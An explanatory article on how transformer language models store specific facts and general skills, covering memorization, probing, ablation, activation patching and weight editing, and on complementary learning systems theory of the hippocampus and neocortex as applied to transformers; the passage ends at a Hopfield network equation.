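# Where neural networks store specific facts and general skills

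## Facts, skills and what it means to locate them in a network

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. It can recite the opening of a famous speech, name the chief executive of a company and follow an instruction nobody has written before. Its designers didn't assign separate parts of the network to speeches or companies. Training adjusts one large set of numbers, the network's weights, and everything the model can do comes from those weights and the text a user supplies.

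Whether training separates specific knowledge from general ability on its own matters in practice. A developer who wants to remove the recipe for a dangerous pathogen from a model, but keep its biology and its reasoning, needs the recipe to be at least partly separable from the rest. One influential account of the brain also gives a theoretical reason to look for this separation. In that account, the brain has a fast store for single experiences and a slow learner for what many experiences share. Applying the idea to language models requires some care in defining "fact" and "skill", and more care in defining "where".

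### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The rest of the network works by adding to this vector, which is therefore a running total, called the "residual stream".

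The additions come from a stack of blocks, anywhere from a dozen to more than a hundred. Each block contains attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weightings, and adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold. This is how "bank" ends up with a different vector after "river" than after "deposited money at the". Then comes an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole update in one line:

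$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the running vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP layer adds.

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. In the simplest version, neuron $n$ has an input pattern $k_n$ and an output pattern $v_n$, and the layer computes

$$f = \sum_n \sigma(h \cdot k_n)\, v_n$$

The product $h \cdot k_n$ measures how well the running vector matches the neuron's input pattern. The function $\sigma$ turns that match into an activation, and the neuron adds its output pattern to the vector in proportion to that activation. A neuron is therefore a bit like an entry in a lookup table, with the input pattern as the key and the output pattern as the value. According to Barolo, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to start looking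 for stored knowledge.

After the last block, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

Training uses the same prediction step on real text. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss is $-\log p$, which is large when $p$ is small. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. A sentence about a chief executive and a worked sum both change the same pool of weights, and neither is labeled as a fact or a skill. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so new information can reach the model only through its context window, the text it can read while answering.

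### Recited text, facts and skills

Verbatim memorization means reproducing a training text word for word when given its beginning. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tests for this by checking whether strings are extractable. A string is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if it immediately follows some $k$-token prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix and always choosing the most likely next token, produces the string. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

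Reciting a quotation is usually good evidence that a model has memorized it, but there are exceptions. The quotation may be in the prompt, and a capable model will repeat a line on request whether or not it ever trained on it. The line may also be guessable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with matched passages the model had never seen. The model produced the exact next ten tokens of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of training passages, so roughly a quarter of such short recitations are not evidence of memorization. Longer recitations are more reliable evidence. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) supplied 64 tokens and required the next 48.

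A fact is a specific association, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, that can't be derived from a general rule and that a model can retrieve from many different wordings. By this definition, a model that completes "Paris is the capital of" but fails on "Which city is the seat of the French government?" is reciting a string and has not stored the fact.

Memorizing a text verbatim and learning the facts in it can depend on different features of the training data. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated documents about invented events, mixed them into ordinary web text, trained models on the mixture and then tested the models on the events. Training on terse, structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, even though the lists were repeated most often because they made up a smaller set. More varied documents, such as news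 articles and blog posts, worked better. Repetition is well known to promote verbatim memorization, but learning a fact seems to require something else, probably variety.

The other condition is that no rule yields the answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks, puts this more precisely. In a pure memorization task, the examples already seen don't help with a new one, beyond showing how common each answer is. Knowing LeBron James's team, for example, doesn't tell you Donovan Mitchell's. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that better methods can shrink the share of a network devoted to skills but not the information content of its facts, which therefore still take up space. It cites an estimate that networks store at most about two bits of factual knowledge per weight.

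A skill is a procedure that works on inputs never seen in training. Suppose a user describes a made-up card game, in which red beats blue unless a green card is on the table, and asks a model who wins a given hand. The model can't have learned this rule in training, so it must get it from the prompt. To answer correctly, it also needs the ability to apply a stated rule, which comes from its weights.

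Models also draw on training data differently for facts and for skills. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. For 55% of the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 documents that most influenced the smaller model's response (30% for the larger model). The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents, even when they existed elsewhere in the sample. But a document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence the others too, as one would expect if the models had learned the method from it. These are estimates from a small sample of the training text, but the contrast is large.

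Two-digit addition fits neither definition well. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, which would fit in a table, and the web presumably contains most of them, so we can't tell from a right answer whether a model added the numbers or looked up the sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the neurons of four models and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of doing either. Given 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a more likely answer. Others respond to the size of an operand or to a remainder, and their combined effect favors 158. Each heuristic covers far more cases than a fact would, but far fewer than the method children learn at school. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found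 that a core of these neurons is used for symbols, word problems and Python code, which looks more like a skill. But Merullo and colleagues found that a weight edit designed to suppress recitation also damages arithmetic.

Very common facts are hard to classify for a different reason. "Paris is the capital of France" is a specific association, and *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) uses it as the stock example of factual knowledge. Yet the rule "name the country's most famous city" gives the right answer for France, Japan and Egypt, though not for Australia. The DeepMind team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals, where adding an "s" usually works but "children" has to be learned separately. A famous fact is also relevant to many sentences about politics, travel and history, so many different inputs may come to rely on the weights that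 hold it. The name of a small company's chief executive can't be guessed with such a rule and is relevant to far fewer sentences. It seems best to treat facts and skills as the ends of a range, with Paris and addition somewhere in the middle.

### What "where" can mean

In the most literal sense, locating a fact means identifying the component that holds it, such as a layer, a neuron or an attention head. The DeepMind team did this for Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They found that five of its MLP layers, about 50,000 neurons in all, could reliably look up which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The team could not work out how those neurons did it, so someone can locate a fact in this sense and may still understand very little about how the network looks it up.

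Knowledge may also be stored as a pattern across many components. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap slightly. A single neuron may then contribute to dozens or hundreds of features.

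The same arrangement is possible in weights, where it matters more for removal. In a network with two weights, 3 and 1, a skill might depend on their sum, 4, and a fact on their difference, 2. Setting either weight to zero damages both the skill and the fact. Setting both weights to 2 removes the fact but preserves the skill, because the difference becomes zero and the sum stays at 4. The fact is stored in a direction in weight space, along which one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, rather than in either weight. Merullo and colleagues look for memorization in such directions by splitting each weight matrix into components with the same dimensions as the matrix and ranking them by loss curvature.

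A model can also draw a fact from its context window. If a user's question names a company's new chief executive, the model can repeat the name without having it stored in its weights, and deleting weights would be the wrong way to correct that answer. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the context window from weights, temporary activations and external stores such as a searchable database. Many deployed systems combine all four, so a correct answer does not show which one supplied the fact.

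### What each kind of experiment can show

Researchers mostly rely on four methods, which measure different things. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict some piece of information from a network's activations. Nikankin and colleagues probed Llama3-8B for the answers to sums and could extract them accurately only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but the network may not use it. Ablation switches off a part of the network and checks what the network can no longer do, which shows whether the part is needed.

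A small hypothetical network shows how these two can differ. It has learned that Lindqvist runs the company Orvane and Moreau runs the company Tassel. It has three parts near its output.

- A is +1 for Orvane and −1 for Tassel, but nothing downstream uses it.
- B is always 1.
- C is +1 for Orvane and −1 for Tassel.

The network multiplies B by C and answers "Lindqvist" if the result is positive and "Moreau" if it is negative. A probe on A always predicts the right name, but ablating A doesn't change the answer. Setting B to zero leaves the network unable to give either answer, even though a probe on B predicts the name no better than chance. Real networks also contain parts like A. The DeepMind team found that information such as "the first name is George" persists all the way through the sports-lookup layers, although it is almost useless for predicting the sport.

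The result also depends on the type of ablation. Nikankin and colleagues replace a part's activation with its average instead of zero. B's average is 1, so B would look irrelevant by that method, while C would still look essential. Backups are a problem for every version of ablation. If the network had a second working copy of C, removing either copy alone might change nothing.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Copying A or B from the Orvane run into the Tassel run leaves the answer as "Moreau", but copying C changes it to "Lindqvist", so C carries the answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used form called causal tracing. In its example, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle" at probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for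 "Space Needle" lowers that to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations a few layers at a time and records how much of the probability returns.

Patching finds a place the answer passes through, but the weights that produced the answer may lie earlier in the network. Salehjahromi and colleagues similarly note that a strong causal effect may mark one important step in a distributed process. The same caution applies to a result from Naganna and colleagues, who took arithmetic problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the correct run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors. The neurons carry the answer in both formats, but the patch copies in the result of a computation that already succeeded, so it doesn't show what went wrong earlier in the failed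 run.

In weight editing, researchers make a lasting change to a model's weights and check whether its answer changes. Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely helped predict where edits would succeed, although one would expect edits to work best where tracing locates the fact. They tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using an editing method called ROME that alters a single MLP layer. Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible shift towards a new, false answer, and edits at nearly every other layer tested achieved over 96%. The correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that by about 0.1 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override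 information that the model accumulates in others.

The same can happen in the invented network. Suppose it has a fourth part, D, which is always 0 and is added to the product of B and C. If we edit D's weights so that it outputs −2 for Orvane and still 0 for everything else, Orvane's score falls from 1 to −1 and the answer changes to "Moreau", while Tassel's answer stays the same. The edit works even though D never held the fact. C is still +1 for Orvane, and switching D off restores "Lindqvist".

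## Complementary learning systems in the brain

Complementary learning systems theory holds that the brain has a fast store and a slow learner. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly developed it in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995) to explain a puzzle about amnesia. In their theory, the fast store is the hippocampus, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, together with some neighboring tissue. The slow learner is the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles most perception, language and reasoning. Much of their argument rests on small artificial neural networks that learn by gradient descent, as transformers do.

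### What amnesia takes away and what it spares

In the 1950s a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of a patient's brain. The patient, known as HM, could no longer form lasting memories of events, and he also lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation. His intelligence was intact, and his older memories apparently were too.

People with damage like HM's can still learn some things. With several sessions of practice, they get better at tracing a figure they see only in a mirror. After studying items that follow a hidden grammar, they are as good as anyone else at judging whether new items follow it. But they are very bad at remembering an arbitrary pair of words, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", after seeing it once or twice.

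Memories formed just before the damage are impaired most, while very old ones seem to survive. In some severe cases this gradient stretches back 15 years or more. A 1992 experiment by Kim and Fanselow, which McClelland and colleagues discuss at length, indicates that something strengthens the neocortical copy of a memory after it is formed. Kim and Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone and a shock in an unfamiliar cage, destroyed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later, and then put the rats back in the cage. Rats that had the operation after one day showed hardly any fear, while rats that had it after 28 days showed clearly more, although their memory was older. This counts against another possible explanation of the gradient, that the brain makes two copies of each memory at the outset, a hippocampal one that fades quickly and a neocortical one that fades slowly. If the neocortical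 copy could only fade, rats that had the operation later would not have shown more fear.

If lasting memories end up in the neocortex, why doesn't the brain store them there from the start? And why can the transfer take years?

### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues looked for answers using a network designed by David Rumelhart. The network takes a thing and a relation as input, such as "robin" and "can", and should output every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". The 15 things range from broad categories such as "living thing" and "plant" to specific kinds such as "rose" and "salmon". Each has its own input unit, and these input units feed eight intermediate units, whose activity serves as the network's internal code for that thing.

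Training took 500 passes through the full set of true statements, with a small weight change after each statement. After 25 passes the codes were still arbitrary, and the code for oak was more like the one for canary than the one for pine. By pass 200 the plants had separated from the animals, and by pass 500 the two trees had similar codes, as did the two flowers, the two birds and the two fish. The network formed these groups without being given them, by developing similar codes for things that required similar answers. McClelland and colleagues then added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing it is. The network gave "sparrow" a code close to those for robin and canary, so it also answered correctly about what sparrows have and can do, wherever the answers for robins and canaries are the same.

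They then taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. In focused learning, they trained it repeatedly on the penguin facts alone. In interleaved learning, they mixed the penguin facts with the old training material. The learning rate was the same in both. With focused learning, the network learned the penguin facts much faster, but it also came to treat the other animals, and to a lesser extent the plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish got slightly better, because fish do swim and don't fly, but its answers about robins and canaries got much worse. With interleaved learning, the network took far longer to learn the penguin facts, but its answers about everything else barely got worse.

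The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had reported a more extreme case in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. They taught a network a list of arbitrary word pairs, then a second list that paired the same first words with different second words ("locomotive" with "banana", for example). People who learn two such lists can still recall more than half of the first after mastering the second. The network forgot virtually all of the first list before it got anything on the second right.

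### Why the same overlap helps and harms

The damage to the robin and the free answers about the sparrow have the same cause. It is easiest to see in a network with a single layer of weights, whose output for an input $x$ is $y = w \cdot x$. Suppose this output is wrong by $d$, meaning the correct answer minus the actual one. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\Delta w = \eta\, d\, x$. Those weights also produce the output for every other input $x'$, which therefore changes by

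$$\Delta y' = \Delta w \cdot x' = \eta\, d\,(x \cdot x')$$

The dot product $x \cdot x'$ measures how much the two inputs overlap. If both inputs have length 1, the dot product is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

For example, let $\eta = 1$, so that one step corrects an error completely, and let 1 mean "yes" and 0 mean "no". Suppose the network outputs 1 for "flies" for both robins and penguins, and we teach it that penguins don't fly, so $d = -1$. If the two birds overlap by 0.8, the penguin's output falls to 0, as it should, but the robin's also falls, to 0.2. Suppose the network also outputs 0 for "lays eggs" for both birds, and we teach it that robins do, so $d = 1$. The penguin's output then rises to 0.8, even though we trained the network only on robins. With an overlap of 0.05, the output for the untrained bird would change by only 0.05 in each case.

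| Overlap | Robin "can fly" after the penguin lesson (should be 1) | Penguin "lays eggs" after the robin lesson (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A network with high overlap generalizes well and forgets badly, and a network with low overlap does the reverse. By 1995 several researchers had reduced catastrophic interference by making a network's codes overlap less. McClelland and colleagues point out that this has a price, because the network then makes much less use of what its items have in common. (In a network with several layers, the formula holds only approximately and for small steps, and the overlap that counts is between the weight changes that the two inputs call for.)

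Interleaving limits the damage while keeping the overlap. Suppose we alternate between the two birds, again at an overlap of 0.8, and fully correct each answer about flying. The penguin lesson lowers the robin's answer to 0.2. Correcting that by 0.8 raises the penguin's answer by 0.8 × 0.8, to 0.64. The next penguin lesson needs a correction of only 0.64, so it lowers the robin's answer by 0.51. Each full round leaves 64% of the previous error, so after ten rounds the penguin's answer is within about 0.01 of the correct value and the robin's is exactly correct. By then the answer about flying depends on the features that robins and penguins don't share. At an overlap of 0.05, a single round would leave an error of 0.0025.

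Learning to tell similar things apart takes many rounds of practice on all of them, which is one reason for the neocortex to learn slowly. McClelland and colleagues add a statistical reason, which is that any single experience is a small and possibly misleading sample of the world. A network that adjusted fully to each experience would always reflect the latest one, whereas a low learning rate averages over many. Their simplest example is keeping a running mean. The best method is to move the estimate $1/n$ of the way toward the $n$th observation, so the steps should be large at first and shrink as experience accumulates.

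### How the fast store keeps memories apart

Some things, such as where a person parked this morning, have to be learned from one occurrence. That memory also mustn't get mixed up with the very similar memory of where they parked yesterday. In the theory, the hippocampus manages this by producing codes that hardly overlap, a process called pattern separation.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland illustrate it in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016) with a toy network that has five input units and ten pair units, one for each pair of inputs. A pair unit is active only when both of its inputs are. Two experiences each activate three inputs and have two in common, an overlap of 67%. Each also activates three pair units, but they share only one, so the overlap falls to 33%. If the units responded to triples instead of pairs, the two experiences would share none. These percentages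 are the dot products in the formula above when each pattern is scaled to length 1, so halving the overlap halves the interference.

In the brain, a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus seems to keep similar memories separate. Around 0.5 to 1% of its neurons are active at a time, compared with 7 to 10% in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies its input. When 1% of neurons are active, two unrelated patterns share, on average, 1% of their active neurons. Rodents also have about a million of these dentate neurons and some 200,000 entorhinal ones, which leaves room for many specific combinations.

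The active dentate neurons select a set of neurons in the next region, CA3, and the connections among those CA3 neurons quickly strengthen, storing the memory. Recall relies on pattern completion, in which part of a memory reactivates the rest. Thinking about this morning's arrival reactivates some of the CA3 neurons, the strengthened connections activate the others, and signals travel back through the entorhinal cortex to recreate the original activity in the neocortex, including the activity that represented the "Level 3" sign. Storing a new pattern and completing an old one compete to some extent. When a new situation overlaps enough with an old one, CA3 tends to complete the old pattern instead of starting a new one, which may be why people sometimes walk to yesterday's parking space.

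Pattern completion also happens without any attempt to remember. While rats rest or sleep, neurons in the hippocampus repeat the firing order from a recent run through a maze, about 20 times faster. This is called replay. According to the theory, each replay gives the neocortex another small training step on that experience. Other experiences come up in between, so the neocortex gets interleaved practice on something that happened only once. Researchers who disrupted these bursts of activity in rats also impaired consolidation, the gradual transfer of memories into the neocortex, which is fairly direct evidence that replay matters.

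McClelland and colleagues put the process into a simple equation. If $S_h$ is the strength of the hippocampal memory, which decays over time, then the strength of the neocortical one, $S_c$, changes each day by

$$\Delta S_c = C\, S_h\,(1 - S_c) - D\, S_c$$

The first term is the gain from replay, which shrinks as the hippocampal memory fades and as the neocortical one approaches its maximum of 1. The second is ordinary forgetting. Their best fit for the consolidation rate $C$ was 0.04 per day in Kim and Fanselow's rats and 0.001 per day in human patients tested on old television shows after electroconvulsive therapy, which disrupts the hippocampus. The neocortex has to learn an experience before the hippocampal memory of it fades, and it tends not to learn arbitrary details in time. Only replays of that one experience reinforce its details, while many other experiences reinforce whatever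 it shares with them.

The equation fits the data reasonably well, but McClelland and colleagues didn't build a working model of the hippocampus. In their simulations of consolidation, a schedule of training examples takes its place. The simulations show that slow, interleaved transfer could produce the amnesia gradient, but they don't test whether the hippocampus could provide such transfer.

### The 2016 revision

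Over the next two decades, experiments challenged the claim that the neocortex has to learn slowly. Kumaran and colleagues describe one in which rats learned to use flavors as cues to where food was in an arena. The rats took several weeks to learn six pairs of flavor and place. After that, they could learn two new pairs from a single exposure to each, and they still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats given new pairs in an unfamiliar arena did not learn them as quickly. So consolidation can take two days or less, provided the new information fits something the animal already knows.

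McClelland returned to the network of plants and animals to test whether it would behave in the same way, and it did. The network quickly learned a new bird that flies, without disturbing what it had already learned. At the same learning rate, it needed slow, interleaved practice to learn a penguin, which swims and doesn't fly, as it had in 1995. This is probably because a typical bird only has to be connected to an existing code, which leaves the weights used for robins and canaries mostly unchanged. The penguin was an unusually hard case, chosen because it contradicted what the network had learned. Kumaran and colleagues therefore amended the theory so that how fast the neocortex learns depends on how well the new material fits its existing knowledge.

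The hippocampus is also involved in some generalization, which is surprising for a system that keeps its memories separate. People who study the pair A and B, and later the pair B and C, can often infer within a single session that A goes with C, and the hippocampus plays a role in this. One explanation is that it merges the pairs into a combined memory when it stores them. Kumaran and colleagues prefer another, in which the pairs remain separate and are linked at recall. A and C each reactivate the pair they belong to, both pairs reactivate B, and B in turn strengthens both pairs, until the network settles into a state in which all three are active together. The experiments so far don't decide between the two explanations. If the second is right, the hippocampus can combine its records without giving up pattern separation, but this takes some extra processing each time.

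### Which memories should move

In the 1995 and 2016 versions of the theory, consolidation is beneficial as long as it is gradual. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, argue that even gradual consolidation can go too far. Their model has three networks. The "teacher" stands for the environment. It multiplies 100 input numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and then adds random noise. The "student" stands for the neocortex and has 100 adjustable weights. The "notebook" stands for the hippocampus and represents each experience by activating a random 100 of its 2,000 units.

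The teacher produces 100 examples and the notebook records each of them at once. In every later round, the notebook reactivates 100 examples at random and the student takes a small gradient step towards reproducing them. Sun and colleagues measured how well the student and the notebook could reproduce the old examples and predict new ones from the same teacher.

Without noise, the student kept improving at both recalling old examples and predicting new ones. In the second setting, the signal was four times as strong as the noise, so a fifth of the variation in the teacher's outputs was random. The student's recall still kept improving, but its predictions improved for a while and then got worse because it had begun to fit its weights to the noise. When the noise was 20 times as strong as the signal, any replay made the student's predictions worse. In all three settings, the notebook recalled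 old examples accurately from the start but predicted new ones poorly.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the brain should stop consolidating a relationship when more replay would make predictions worse, and leave the rest in the hippocampus. The brain could in principle find that point by keeping a few memories out of replay and testing its predictions on them, though they doubt that it literally does this. A cruder guide is how fast the student learns at first, since it learns predictable material faster. Unlimited replay does the most harm when the number of examples matches the number of weights (100 of each), which is also when well-regulated replay has the greatest advantage over learning from each example once.

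A relationship can be predictable in this sense without following from any rule. Sun and colleagues give the example of the capital of France. Nothing about the word "Paris" makes it the answer, but the answer is always the same, so they count it as free of noise and expect the neocortex to learn it fully. By contrast, if a girl spends a day at a lake and her father's shirt happens to match the strawberries, the memory of that coincidence should stay in the hippocampus. The theory also implies that a reliable statement heard rarely should consolidate better than a falsehood heard often, unless the brain uses frequency as a shortcut for judging reliability.

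The model can reproduce most of the amnesia patterns that researchers have reported. Deleting the notebook impairs recent memories more than old ones when the material is predictable, and impairs both equally severely when it is unpredictable. This match with past studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody yet has a way to measure how predictable the material in a real memory experiment was. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the match depends on plausible guesses about predictability.

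### Facts and skills both end up in the neocortex

McClelland and colleagues see "no special distinction" between remembering an event, knowing a fact and knowing what a category is like. All three depend on the hippocampus at first, and all three can end up in the neocortex, so the theory doesn't assign facts to the hippocampus and skills to the neocortex. For example, someone might first hear Neil Armstrong's words from the Moon on television, at a party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. If the words come up again in many other settings, the neocortex will retain them without the details of the party.

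Facts and skills are both learned through many small changes to connections. Repeating the same content, such as a word and its meaning, produces specific knowledge, while different examples of one regular relationship, such as that between spelling and sound, produce a skill. Facts and skills can also share connections. The "i" in "pint" breaks the usual pronunciation rules but the other letters follow them, and a single network can learn such exceptions and still pronounce made-up words correctly. McClelland and colleagues think that most facts also combine arbitrary and regular parts. The date of John F. Kennedy's assassination is arbitrary, but understanding the event takes general knowledge about presidents, motorcades and rifles.

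Some people who lost much of the hippocampus in childhood still learned facts, which suggests that facts do not stay there. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people with such damage, which one had suffered at birth, another by the age of 4 and the third at the age of 9. They had great difficulty remembering events, in the laboratory and in everyday life, but *Slowly learned but not forgotten* recounts that their intelligence, literacy and general knowledge had developed normally. Vargha-Khadem's group proposed that people need the hippocampus to remember what happens to them but not necessarily to learn facts, and Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) argued for the same view.

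Later cases look similar. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, report on 18 patients with an average IQ of 95, close to the population average of 100. They averaged 61 on a comparable memory scale, against 108 for a control group, but did very well on vocabulary tests. One patient, Jon, climbed 171 steps out of an underground station because the lift was broken. When he reached the laboratory, he said he had taken the lift, because he always does.

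Jon's general knowledge was slightly better than that of eight university students, so he had clearly learned many facts. When researchers taught him and the students new facts, the students could reliably recall them after three presentations, while Jon could recall only half of them after six. Twelve weeks later the gap had nearly closed, mostly because the students had forgotten so much. Jon recalled 17% of the facts from the first session and the students recalled 20%. This is roughly what one would expect from a slow learning system working without a fast store.

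Still, these children learned a surprising amount, given how slowly the adult neocortex seems to consolidate memories. McClelland and colleagues predicted in 1995 that younger amnesic patients would pick up regularities much faster than older ones, because the reasoning about running averages implies that the neocortex should change quickly in early life and slowly later on. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest instead that a very young brain can reorganize itself around the damage. Either explanation would account for why adults fare worse.

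Adults fare much worse. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to teach HM eight rare words, such as "manumit". Control participants needed about seven trials on average. HM learned none of the words, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335 trials. He learned a little about people who became famous after his operation, but far less than other people did. Duff and colleagues conclude that factual memory depends on the hippocampus just as memory for events does. The children's results don't rule this out, because their hippocampi were 28 to 62% smaller than normal and the remaining tissue may have helped them learn.

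This dispute is mainly about how the brain learns new facts. HM could still answer questions about facts he had learned long before his operation, which is hard to explain if those facts were stored in the tissue the surgeon removed. Duff and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may also help maintain and use older knowledge, but that is a weaker claim than saying the knowledge is stored there.

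Multiple trace theory, an influential rival to the 1995 account, differs from it on memories of events. As Steinvorth et al. (2005) summarize the theory, recalling an event always requires the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, however old the memory is, but factual knowledge becomes independent of that region over time. On the 1995 account, the memory of an event can become independent too, if the hippocampus replays it often enough.

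The case of a patient known as K.C., described in *Memory as Social Glue*, fits multiple trace theory better. K.C. lost nearly all of the hippocampus on both sides in a motorcycle accident. He could no longer relive events from any period of his life, but he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident. His brain damage was widespread, so the loss of the hippocampus may not be the only cause. Still, Kumaran and colleagues accept that the details of an event may depend on the hippocampus and nearby tissue for as long as a person retains them, which brings their version somewhat closer to multiple trace theory. Sun and colleagues also expect some memories to stay in the hippocampus permanently, but in their model these are the unpredictable memories, whereas in multiple trace theory they are the detailed ones. An experiment could distinguish the two theories by using material that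 is both detailed and completely predictable. Both theories expect established facts to survive without the hippocampus.

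## What the theory predicts about transformers

A transformer has no hippocampus, so anyone applying the theory to one must first decide which of its parts, if any, does the same job. Salehjahromi and colleagues warn against calling a component an artificial hippocampus merely because it takes part in retrieval. In the theory, a fast store must record something new after a single exposure, keep it separate from similar records, and retain it long enough for the slow learner to benefit.

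The theory's fast store and slow learner could correspond to parts of a transformer in two main ways. On the context reading, the context window is the fast store and all the weights are the slow learner. On the weights reading, some of the weights work like a fast store, with sparse codes specific to single items. The difference matters for removing knowledge. If the weights reading is right, developers may be able to remove a dangerous recipe, much as HM's surgeon removed recent memories, without lowering the model's intelligence. If the context reading is right, everything a model learned in training is in the slow learner, where facts and skills can share connections.

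### The context window as the fast store

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a full version of the context reading as part of a theory of social norms. It compares pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, to slow learning in the neocortex, because pretraining builds general knowledge through many small weight changes. It compares reading a prompt to fast recording in the hippocampus, because the model can use a new detail at once without changing its weights. It compares fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new material, to consolidation.

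*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), which McClelland coauthored, makes a similar comparison and adds a reason for having a fast store. In 1995 the main reason was that it protects old knowledge from new. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a record of the original experience also helps with questions that come up only later. They draw on a classic finding about rats, which ignored food and water in a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, but went straight to the right place when they later needed one or the other. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue impairs this ability in some experiments but not others. Lampinen and colleagues argue that gradient descent mostly fails to provide this ability, because it changes the weights to improve the answers needed during training, not to prepare for other questions.

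Writing alone, McClelland has also made the comparison, saying that "in a sense" today's AI systems have complementary learning systems too. This appears in the abstract of *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The abstract also proposes building more brain-like models to overcome current models' limitations. In slides for another talk, *Capturing Intelligence in Brains and Machines*, McClelland notes that people rely on a special fast system for new information, and lists using this insight as a next step for models. That step would be unnecessary if the context window already did everything the hippocampus does.

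The biggest difference is that the hippocampus can hold a memory for years, while a context window is empty at the start of the next conversation. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, therefore compare learning from the context window to working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once, which depends on the prefrontal cortex. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, also treat the context window as working memory. They give the hippocampus's role to external stores, such as a database of notes from which software copies relevant entries into the context window. The formal model of Leibo and colleagues also includes such a store, which they link to the hippocampus.

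The idea that the context window acts as the fast store is most convincing when the fast store also includes an external store that can refill the window. Without one, a model is more like the patient HM after his operation.

### What attention has in common with a Hopfield network

McClelland's 2026 abstract uses the modern Hopfield network as a bridge between the brain and transformers. A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, stores a set of patterns and turns a partial or noisy version of one into the complete pattern. This is pattern completion, as in the hippocampal region CA3. Modern versions make the stored patterns compete more sharply, so that a network can hold more of them. Given a cue $q$ and stored patterns $k_1, \dots, k_N$, one step of a modern Hopfield network produces

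$$q_{\text{new}} = \sum_n a_n k_n, \qquad a_n = \frac{e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_n}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\, q \cdot k_m}}$$

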